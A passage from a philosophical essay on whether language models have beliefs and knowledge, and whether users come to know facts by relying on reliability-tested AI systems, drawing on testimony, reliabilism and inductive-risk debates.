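where logit(z) = ln(z / (1 − z)). They estimate α and β from the data and require β to be positive, so that a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. For example, if β is 2 and α is 2.77, the model says yes about 4% of the time when z is 5%, half the time when z is 20%, and 94% of the time when z is 50%. It then acts roughly as if its threshold were 20%.

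The researchers inferred z from some of a model's responses and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but they were much less accurate for weaker models. Predictions for the best models stayed accurate even for a kind of instruction, or a whole area, that the researchers had left out when fitting the formula. The best models' stated probabilities also summarized their beliefs well, recovering over 90% of the predictive performance. Weaker models were often more reluctant to say yes when the prompt described a bet, but this effect largely disappeared in the strongest models.

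In the same test, a single number inside an electronic thermostat could predict several responses, such as displaying the temperature, opening a vent above 25 degrees and sounding an alarm above 30. But an engineer had to build each of those responses separately. The best models came much closer to how a person uses a belief, because they applied what they had worked out about a patient to new instructions in ordinary language, including instructions about costs and bets.

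The test covers only single decisions about questions with two possible answers. It also measures coherence rather than truth, so a model with a firm but mistaken belief could do just as well as one with a true belief. Smolin and Wilder accept that a skeptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

They also ask whether the belief belongs to the *model*, meaning one set of trained weights, or the *instance*, meaning the model together with the text of one conversation. They had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers to a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. So two conversations with the same model may involve different beliefs on uncertain questions. The difference should be much smaller for a stable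 fact like Australia's capital, but a certificate for a model would have to cover the instances its users talk to.

### Knowledge without belief

Perhaps a system doesn't need beliefs to know facts. In 1966 the philosopher Colin Radford described Jean, a French Canadian who sincerely says that he knows no English history. When a friend presses him to guess when Queen Elizabeth I died, he correctly says 1603, and he gets some other dates right too. He once learned these dates but has forgotten doing so. Radford argued that Jean knows the date of her death, because he learned it and still remembers it, but doesn't believe it, because he thinks he is only guessing.

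Armstrong replied that Jean believes it without realizing that he does. One could also say that Jean doesn't know the date until he remembers learning it. Ordinary judgments give Radford some support. In experiments that Blake Myers-Schulz and Eric Schwitzgebel published in 2013, most people said a similar nervous examinee knew the answer, and far fewer said she believed it.

A language model can be in a similar position. System B in the earlier example stated only 60% confidence in its correct answers about capitals. If belief requires high confidence, as Fierro and colleagues assume in their definitions, System B doesn't believe any of those answers, but it could still know them all if Radford is right about Jean.

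Other philosophers replace belief with ability. Hetherington, in *Knowledge as Potential for Action*, argues that all knowledge is knowing how to act, and that it need not be a kind of belief. Brogaard (2012), in *Knowledge-How*, holds that some states of knowledge don't entail belief but do require practical abilities. Campbell builds on John Hyman's view that knowledge is, roughly, the ability to be guided by facts. These views face a version of the thermometer problem when applied to machines, which have many abilities. A philosopher who counts any reliable response as an ability will have to say that the thermometer knows. If being guided by a fact means using it for many purposes, showing that a machine knows the fact takes much the same evidence as showing that it believes it.

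Timothy Williamson, who defends a *knowledge-first* view, argues that knowing is a mental state in its own right and cannot be broken down into belief, truth and some further ingredient. He instead explains belief in terms of knowledge, so that to believe a tree is a sequoia is, roughly, to act as if one knew it. Psychologists who study how people attribute mental states also usually count knowledge as a mental state.

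On this view, a machine still needs beliefs to have knowledge, because Williamson accepts that people believe what they know. But the view threatens the structure of the certification argument, which treats knowledge as made up of a belief, its truth and a reliable process. If knowledge has no such components, a system could have all three and still not know, as Gettier cases already suggest. Reliability would then be evidence of knowledge, not part of what knowledge is.

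### A survey of philosophers and computer scientists

Fierro and colleagues asked 105 people about these questions in 2024. About half considered themselves philosophers and just over a third computer scientists.

| Question | Answer | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do language models know things now? | Yes | 11% | 34% |
| | No | 54% | 31% |
| Could they know things, in theory? | Yes | 24% | 55% |
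| | No | 33% | 21% |

The remaining respondents were undecided or gave no clear answer. Only 22% of the philosophers and 7% of the computer scientists ruled out knowledge in all nonhumans, but that question covered animals as well as machines.

The percentages correspond to small groups of about 53 philosophers and 38 computer scientists, so the 11% is about six people. Even if the computer scientists had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for their 34% would run from about 20% to 51%. The philosophers mostly reported knowing more about epistemology and the computer scientists more about language models, so the disagreement could reflect different ideas of knowledge, of what models do, or both. Respondents were judging the models of 2024, which were much less capable than today's.

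The survey asked about knowledge, not belief. Someone who answered "no" may have thought that models have no beliefs, that their beliefs lack justification, or that models make too many mistakes. Only the last of these opinions should change just because later models score better.

There was more agreement about definitions. The most popular definition among philosophers was the one based on intellectual virtue, which requires a belief to come from a process aimed at truth. It was accepted by 62% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists. 84% of philosophers disagreed with the statement meant to represent Williamson's view. But Fierro and colleagues describe that view as making truth relative to the knower, which Williamson does not hold, so the figure is weak evidence of what philosophers think of his actual view.

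### Which positions a reliability test can help decide

Goddu and colleagues object to what language models are, not to how often they are right, so no test score could persuade them. A test is most useful to someone who accepts Paul's definition, because it measures the reliable success in a context that the definition requires. Cappelen and Dever's argument also requires the system to answer reliably, but anyone who rejects their step from correct answers to knowledge can accept a perfect score and still not be convinced that the system knows anything.

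Testing a model under changed conditions can help decide between Grzankowski and colleagues and critics who use the robustness strategy. If the model fails whenever the wording changes, the critics have a better explanation of its earlier successes. If it keeps succeeding, they lose that argument, though they may find another. A test can also support Radford's verdict in a particular case. A person might guess the year of one monarch's death, but someone who hesitantly gives the right year for 30 out of 40 monarchs must have retained something.

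A score on a test of capital cities is not enough to show that a model meets Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria for belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The test provides settled facts for checking a probe's accuracy, but testers also need negations and combined statements to check coherence, other subjects to check uniformity, and edits to the model's internal states to check use.

Interpretationists would want the test to examine the model's decisions as well as its answers. The designer of the capitals test could add tasks that depend on a fact without asking for it. For example, the designer could ask the model to book a flight for someone who has to speak at Australia's parliament the next morning, and offer it a bet at stated odds that the parliament sits in Sydney. A model that answers "Canberra" in the quiz, but books the flight to Sydney and takes the bet, has answered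 correctly without acting as if it believed its answer.

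## Whether the user knows by relying on a tested system

A person can know the temperature by reading a thermometer, even though the thermometer knows nothing. If language models are like thermometers in this respect, a certificate could be evidence of what their users know. A pupil who reads on the screen that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and believes it, has a true belief, and nobody doubts that pupils have beliefs. The certification argument can then replace its premise about what the system believes with the premise that a pupil's true belief is knowledge if it comes from trusting a system that has proved reliable in tests.

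Grindrod defends a similar claim in *Computational Beliefs*, describing reliable, safe and sensitive beliefs based on machine learning outputs. Vandenburgh, however, denies that users gain knowledge from a system that depends on a shortcut that could easily have failed. In a talk at UC Irvine's *Epistemology of AI Conference* (2026), Nikolaj Pedersen also argued that many true beliefs based on AI violate the safety condition, citing the tiny image changes that fool classifiers. Some philosophers hold a principle implying that nobody can learn a fact from being told it by a source that doesn't know it, which would rule out the pupil's knowledge.

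### Can a source pass on knowledge it lacks?

Robert Audi argues that a speaker can't give a listener knowledge by telling them something unless the speaker knows it. Jennifer Lackey's best-known counterexample, which Carter and Nickel discuss in *On Testimony and Transmission*, is a teacher called Stella. Stella believes in creationism on faith, but she recognizes that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against it and thinks a teacher should present what the evidence supports. After consulting reliable sources, she tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The pupils believe this and seem to know it, although Stella doesn't know it because she doesn't believe it. According to Philosophy Now's *Learning from Words*, Lackey concludes that people learn from a speaker's words, not from the speaker's beliefs.

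If Lackey is right, a system with no beliefs could still give its users knowledge. But Stella has beliefs about the evidence and chooses what to teach because of them. Carter and Nickel may offer a closer match in Ian, an eight-year-old who relays a help line's instructions to his father without understanding them. Defenders of Audi's principle can say that Ian only passes on someone else's words, like a voice message machine, and that his father learns from the help line.

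Paul Faulkner makes a similar reply about Stella: somebody earlier in the chain knew about human evolution, and that is enough. This reply also covers "Canberra", since many of the people who wrote the model's training text knew Australia's capital. Carter and Nickel therefore describe a case where nobody in the chain knows. A physicist detects a new particle and two others confirm the result, but all three refuse to believe it because it conflicts with their religion. Stella then teaches a class that the particle exists. The students seem to know this, although neither Stella nor the physicists believe it. Tyler Burge responds to such cases by saying that the chain as a whole has the knowledge. Carter and Nickel worry that this is dogmatic, since scientific instruments can give people knowledge without knowing anything.

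The dispute matters most when a system combines facts from several documents into a correct conclusion that none of their authors had drawn. Nobody in the chain knows that conclusion, so Faulkner's reply doesn't apply. On Lackey's view, a reader could still learn it from the system if the system's statements of that kind are reliable. A test that asks only for well-known facts would not show that they are.

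Audi also objects that Stella's testimony is unsafe if Stella would teach whatever the school required, true or false. This objection is serious for a model that answers "Canberra" to most users but "Sydney" to a user who sounds sure. Baggio's *Counter-Closure Principles in the Age of Complex Software Systems* examines the general principles behind such doubts. Roughly, these principles imply that people can't gain knowledge by relying on something that was not itself knowledge.

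### Outputs as evidence without content

Stella's words at least mean something, but Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, ask whether an AI system's output does. In their story, a bank rejects Lucie's mortgage application because a neural network called SmartCredit gave her a credit score of 550. Lucie asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her the network's calculations and explains how programmers trained it to match the scores that human assessors had given in millions of old cases. The bank adds that the same program could have learned to estimate political affiliation from different training data. Lucie finds this too abstract to help, because she wants to know why she in particular got 550.

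One answer is that the number has no meaning but is still evidence. A tree's rings are evidence of its age, although they are not a statement about it. The bank may likewise have found that people with low numbers often fail to repay their loans. On this view, "Canberra" on a screen is a sign that Canberra is the capital, and a reliability test measures how closely such signs match the facts. Cappelen and Dever invent a "dismissive sceptic", Alfred, who sees no need for a philosophical theory of what outputs mean, but they think we need to attribute content to these systems. Otherwise, Lucie can't tell what to change before applying again, and the bank will find it harder to work out when SmartCredit makes mistakes.

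Treating outputs as evidence with no meaning of their own, like tree rings, works better for credit scores than for sentences. Someone had to discover that a tree adds about one ring a year before anyone could use rings to tell a tree's age. A bank can likewise check how often people with a score of 550 repay. But a language model can produce a sentence that nobody has seen before, so there is no record of how often that sentence goes with any particular fact. Both the user and a tester who marks the sentence true or false have to rely on what its words ordinarily mean.

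### Greco's four models

In *The Transmission of Knowledge*, Greco distinguishes generating knowledge, which is coming to know something for oneself, from transmitting it, which is coming to know it from someone else. Greco's abstract for a talk at the UC Irvine conference names four models of how people might gain knowledge from generative AI. The names suggest that the models differ as follows, and a reliability test has to meet different requirements under each.

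| Model | How the user comes to know | What a test would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| External instrument | By reading the output, as one reads a thermometer | The outputs match the facts in the stated conditions, and users interpret them correctly |
| Artificial agent | By being told, as by an informed person | The system knows the facts or, if Lackey is right, makes reliable statements about them |
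| Extended agent | Through an ability that the person and the system have together | The pair is reliable, including when the system alone would be wrong |
| Group agent | By being told by an organization that includes the system | The organization's whole procedure is reliable, including its checks and corrections |

On the instrument model, a certificate resembles the calibration record of a laboratory scale. In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) argues that this comparison fails for neural networks used in science. Scientists trust a mercury thermometer because of the physical process it uses, and a simulation because it follows a procedure based on theory. They have no comparable understanding of how a neural network reaches its outputs. Duede also argues that a good test record can't make up for this lack of understanding, because of underspecification and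 because unusual cases can be more common than a test suggests. This problem is serious for predictions about new materials, but less so for a list of 200 capitals that a tester can check in full.

The artificial agent model raises the doubts about machine belief again. Greco compares sharing knowledge to passing a ball, which takes two parties acting together, and it is unclear whether a language model can do its part. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, rejects both the view that such beliefs are based on an instrument and the view that they are based on testimony. Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, describes Freiman's alternative as "quasi-testimony" and defends the idea of AI testimony.

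An extended agent is a person together with a tool that has become part of how the person thinks. Testing an AI system alone would not show how reliable the person and the system are together. The Swedish breast screening trial came closer to showing this because it measured how many cancers radiologists found with the system's help.

The group model covers organizations such as the UN Population Commission, an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*. The commission's members studied different regions separately, so before their report appeared, no member believed everything in it or had evidence for all of it. A pupil may similarly learn from a school's information service as a whole if it consists of a model, a database and two librarians who correct mistakes.

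Greco suggests that different models may suit different technologies. The same language model could be an instrument for a researcher who runs it on 10,000 documents but part of a group for the school's pupils, so one certificate might not serve both.

### Aware of the certificate, or only covered by it

Suppose two pupils, Ana and Ben, ask a certified system for Australia's capital, and both believe its answer. Ana has read the certificate, but Ben has never heard of it and uses the system because it is on the school's computers.

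Philosophers disagree about whether Ben's belief is justified. *Reductionists* hold that hearers need positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, and that these reasons must not rest on testimony. Ben has no such reasons. Ana may not have them either, since the certificate is the testers' testimony, but she could check a sample of the system's answers herself. *Non-reductionists* hold that people may believe what they are told unless they have reason to doubt it. If the same rule applies to machines, both pupils' beliefs are justified. Reductionists object that this permits gullibility. Non-reductionists reply that if reductionism were true, small children could not learn from their parents.

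A reliabilist can say that Ben is justified because the process behind his belief is reliable, even if he doesn't know that it is reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection. Suppose Rebecca is a reliable source and Umar is not, but you have no reason to trust one more than the other. It seems odd that you would be justified in believing Rebecca but not Umar. Ben would be in this position if the school's computers had two similar programs and only one deserved its certificate.

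The difference seems less odd if we ask what Ben knows. In an example from Sanford Goldberg, Wilma believes her reliable friend Fred when he tells her where Barney is. In one version, Fred knows where Barney is. In the other, he makes up an answer that happens to be true. Wilma has the same reasons for her belief in both versions, but she seems to know where Barney is only in the first. Similarly, if Ana's certificate were forged and the system only guessed well that day, reading the certificate would not give her knowledge.

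Being covered by a certificate may not be enough either. Lackey describes Quinn, who believes everything his friend Kevin says and would keep believing him despite massive evidence that he was lying. According to Lackey, Quinn doesn't gain knowledge from Kevin even when Kevin knows what he is saying is true. A pupil who believed anything on a screen would be in a similar position. A user can also make the combined process more reliable by rejecting wrong answers. If the system gets 196 of 200 capitals right, and the user rejects two of the four wrong answers and none of the right ones, 196 of the user's 198 beliefs are true, or 99%.

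Ben may also ask questions outside the certified range without noticing, for instance in Turkish or about chemistry. Ana can recognize such questions because she has read the exclusions. A developer could make the system decline such questions, which would protect Ben even if he read nothing.

Edward Mark's account, presented at the same conference, requires the user to be aware of the model's reliability. It treats a language model as a reporter of what an expert would say. On this account, a user is justified in believing a claim only if the expert is an authority on the subject, the expert asserts the claim, the model reliably reports it, and the user justifiably believes that the model is a reliable reporter. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* similarly argues that where errors could have serious moral or legal consequences, the people responsible must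 assess the system rather than assume that it is correct.

### Users' implicit reliabilism

Many people rely on systems they can't explain. In *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, Smart, James and colleagues (2020) argue that these users implicitly adopt reliabilism. They compare a bird classifier to an expert bird-watcher who recognizes a pink-spotted flycatcher but can't say exactly how. A novice who guesses the same species is also right, but only the expert is justified. If the classifier is as reliable as the expert, a user can be justified in believing its output without an explanation. Smart and colleagues therefore think demands for explainable AI are probably misplaced if their only purpose is to justify belief.

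They infer this implicit reliabilism from how widely people have adopted machine learning, not from a survey of users. Widespread use fits other explanations too. For example, someone may rely on a system because "it was right the last 50 times", which is a reason an internalist would also accept.

Smart and colleagues find reliabilism insufficient when a decision about a person needs moral as well as epistemic justification. Their main example is COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a prisoner will reoffend. A prisoner can't present extenuating circumstances to the program, and its score describes a statistical group, not the causes of one person's behavior. Smart and colleagues argue that people must be able to contest such a decision and hold someone accountable for it, and that even a very high success rate doesn't make this possible. They recommend surrounding the system with a moral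 "wrapper" of human procedures that do.

Today's chatbots respond to new information, so a user can often argue with one. But getting a chatbot to change its answer is different from having a right to appeal, and a system that changed its answers too easily would be less reliable.

### Trust in opaque systems in science

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that accountability matters for knowledge as well as morality. Scientists depend on colleagues whose work they can't check, and many philosophers hold that this requires trust, not just reliance. A rope we rely on can disappoint us by breaking, but a colleague we trust can betray us by inventing data. Scientists can use an instrument they don't understand because they trust the people who designed it and do understand it.

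Koskinen argues that this fails for many AI systems because even their developers can't follow how the systems reach their results, so no one can take full, informed responsibility for how they work. According to computational reliabilism, such a system's record justifies relying on it. Koskinen objects that this view leaves out the difference between reliance and trust.

Koskinen also considers whether a scientist and an AI system could form an extended agent, with the scientist taking responsibility for both. Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard require the human part of such an agent to notice when something goes wrong. A scientist would notice if a classifier labeled a seagull a toaster, but might miss a subtler error. Andy Clark doesn't require this monitoring, because people don't monitor their own memories either. She replies that science has stricter standards than everyday life.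 Historians, for instance, don't accept people's recollections without question.

Requiring someone to understand the whole process may be too demanding. Drug companies take responsibility for drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands, and testers can take responsibility for how they chose the questions and marked the answers. Scientists could then trust the testers and rely on the system. The tests would support a claim about how often the system is right, but nobody could explain why it gave a particular answer, and Koskinen thinks this explanation is what is missing.

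### How reliable is enough?

Suppose a system answers 98% of questions on medicines correctly. A doctor at a pub quiz is allowed to use it, and asks it for the usual maximum daily dose of paracetamol for a healthy adult. It correctly answers "4 grams". The next morning, the doctor asks the same question before writing a prescription and gets the same answer.

If p is the probability that the answer is right, L the cost of acting on a wrong answer, and C the cost of checking, it is worth acting without checking when

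(1 − p) × L < C, which means p > 1 − C/L

If a wrong answer at the quiz is ten times as bad as having to check, the threshold is 90%, and the doctor can answer without checking. The threshold rises to 99.999% if a wrong prescription is 100,000 times as bad as having to check, and the doctor should then look up the dose. By the rule of three, testers would need about 300,000 correct answers in a row to support such a low error rate.

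The argument from *inductive risk* applies this thought to science. Evidence rarely proves a hypothesis, so scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept one, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. In a well-known 1953 version of the argument, Richard Rudner said that we should demand stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He concluded that scientists must make value judgments as part of their work.

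Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists could report probabilities and let others decide what to accept. A certificate seems to do this, since it gives bounds on a rate and lets the user choose the threshold. But testers still have to choose a confidence level and decide how to mark doubtful answers. Heather Douglas pointed out in 2000 that similar choices arise throughout research, for example when pathologists classify borderline slides of rat livers. Koskinen notes that scientists have to trust their colleagues to make such choices acceptably. When an opaque classifier sorts the slides, perhaps nobody has decided how to treat the borderline ones.

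Inductive risk concerns when to accept a claim. Some philosophers, including Jeremy Fantl, Matthew McGrath and Jason Stanley, argue that practical stakes also affect what a person knows. They argue that if you know something, you may act on it. The doctor may act on the system's answer at the quiz but not when writing the prescription the next morning. On their view, the doctor therefore knows the maximum dose at the quiz but, with the same evidence, does not know it when writing the prescription.

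This conclusion is hard to accept, because the doctor hasn't forgotten or learned anything overnight. One alternative is that the standards for using the word "know" are stricter in the clinic. Another is that knowing something doesn't always entitle a person to act on it. In Jessica Brown's example, a surgeon knows which kidney to remove but should still check the patient's notes before operating.

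If stakes affect knowledge, a certificate alone can't establish that users know, because the testers can't foresee what every user will do with an answer. If stakes affect only how users should act, the doctor may know the dose in both places, but the certificate still has to give the success rate so that the doctor can decide whether to check.

### What "knows" adds to "is reliable"

Once we have a success rate and a threshold for each use, it may seem unnecessary to ask whether anyone knows. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates observes that a guide with a true opinion about the road to Larissa will get travelers there as well as a guide who knows the way. The *swamping problem* is an objection to reliabilism that builds on this point. Linda Zagzebski has argued that a good cup of coffee tastes no better because a reliable machine made it. Reliability likewise seems valuable only because it tends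 to produce true beliefs. If the belief that Canberra is the capital of Australia is true, its reliable source seems to add no value.

Alvin Goldman and Erik Olsson reply that a reliable source makes *further* true beliefs more likely. A pupil who learned "Canberra" from a system that is right 98% of the time will probably get a correct answer about Peru from it too, while a lucky guesser probably won't guess right again. This explains why a school should keep the system, but it is a weaker explanation of why the pupil's belief about Canberra is better than the guesser's. Socrates' own answer is that true opinions tend to run away unless one ties them down with reasons. A pupil who only guessed "Canberra" may abandon that answer when a confident friend says "Sydney".

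Another reply is that knowledge entitles people to do certain things. Timothy Williamson argues that one should assert something only if one knows it. This would explain why "How do you know?" is a fair challenge to almost any statement, and why it sounds wrong to say "Canberra is the capital, but I don't know that it is". On similar principles, knowledge entitles people to act on a fact or to stop inquiring, as in the case of the bus company. On this view, a user who knows can say "Canberra is the capital", while one who has only a success rate should say "The system gives Canberra, and it is usually right".

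These principles are controversial. Lackey also uses Stella against the rule that people should assert only what they know, because Stella seems to do nothing wrong by teaching a theory she does not know to be true. If good evidence is enough for assertion, a user who has read the certificate may be entitled to say "Canberra is the capital" without settling whether they know it.

The difference between knowledge and a success rate also matters when a user combines answers. Suppose a pupil copies 35 capitals from the system into an essay. If each answer has a 98% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all 35 are right is 0.98³⁵, or about 49%. Many philosophers think that someone who knows each of 35 facts can know the whole list by combining them. On that view, if 98% reliability is enough for knowledge and all the answers happen to be right, the pupil can know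 that the list contains no mistakes, even though it was slightly more likely than not to contain one.
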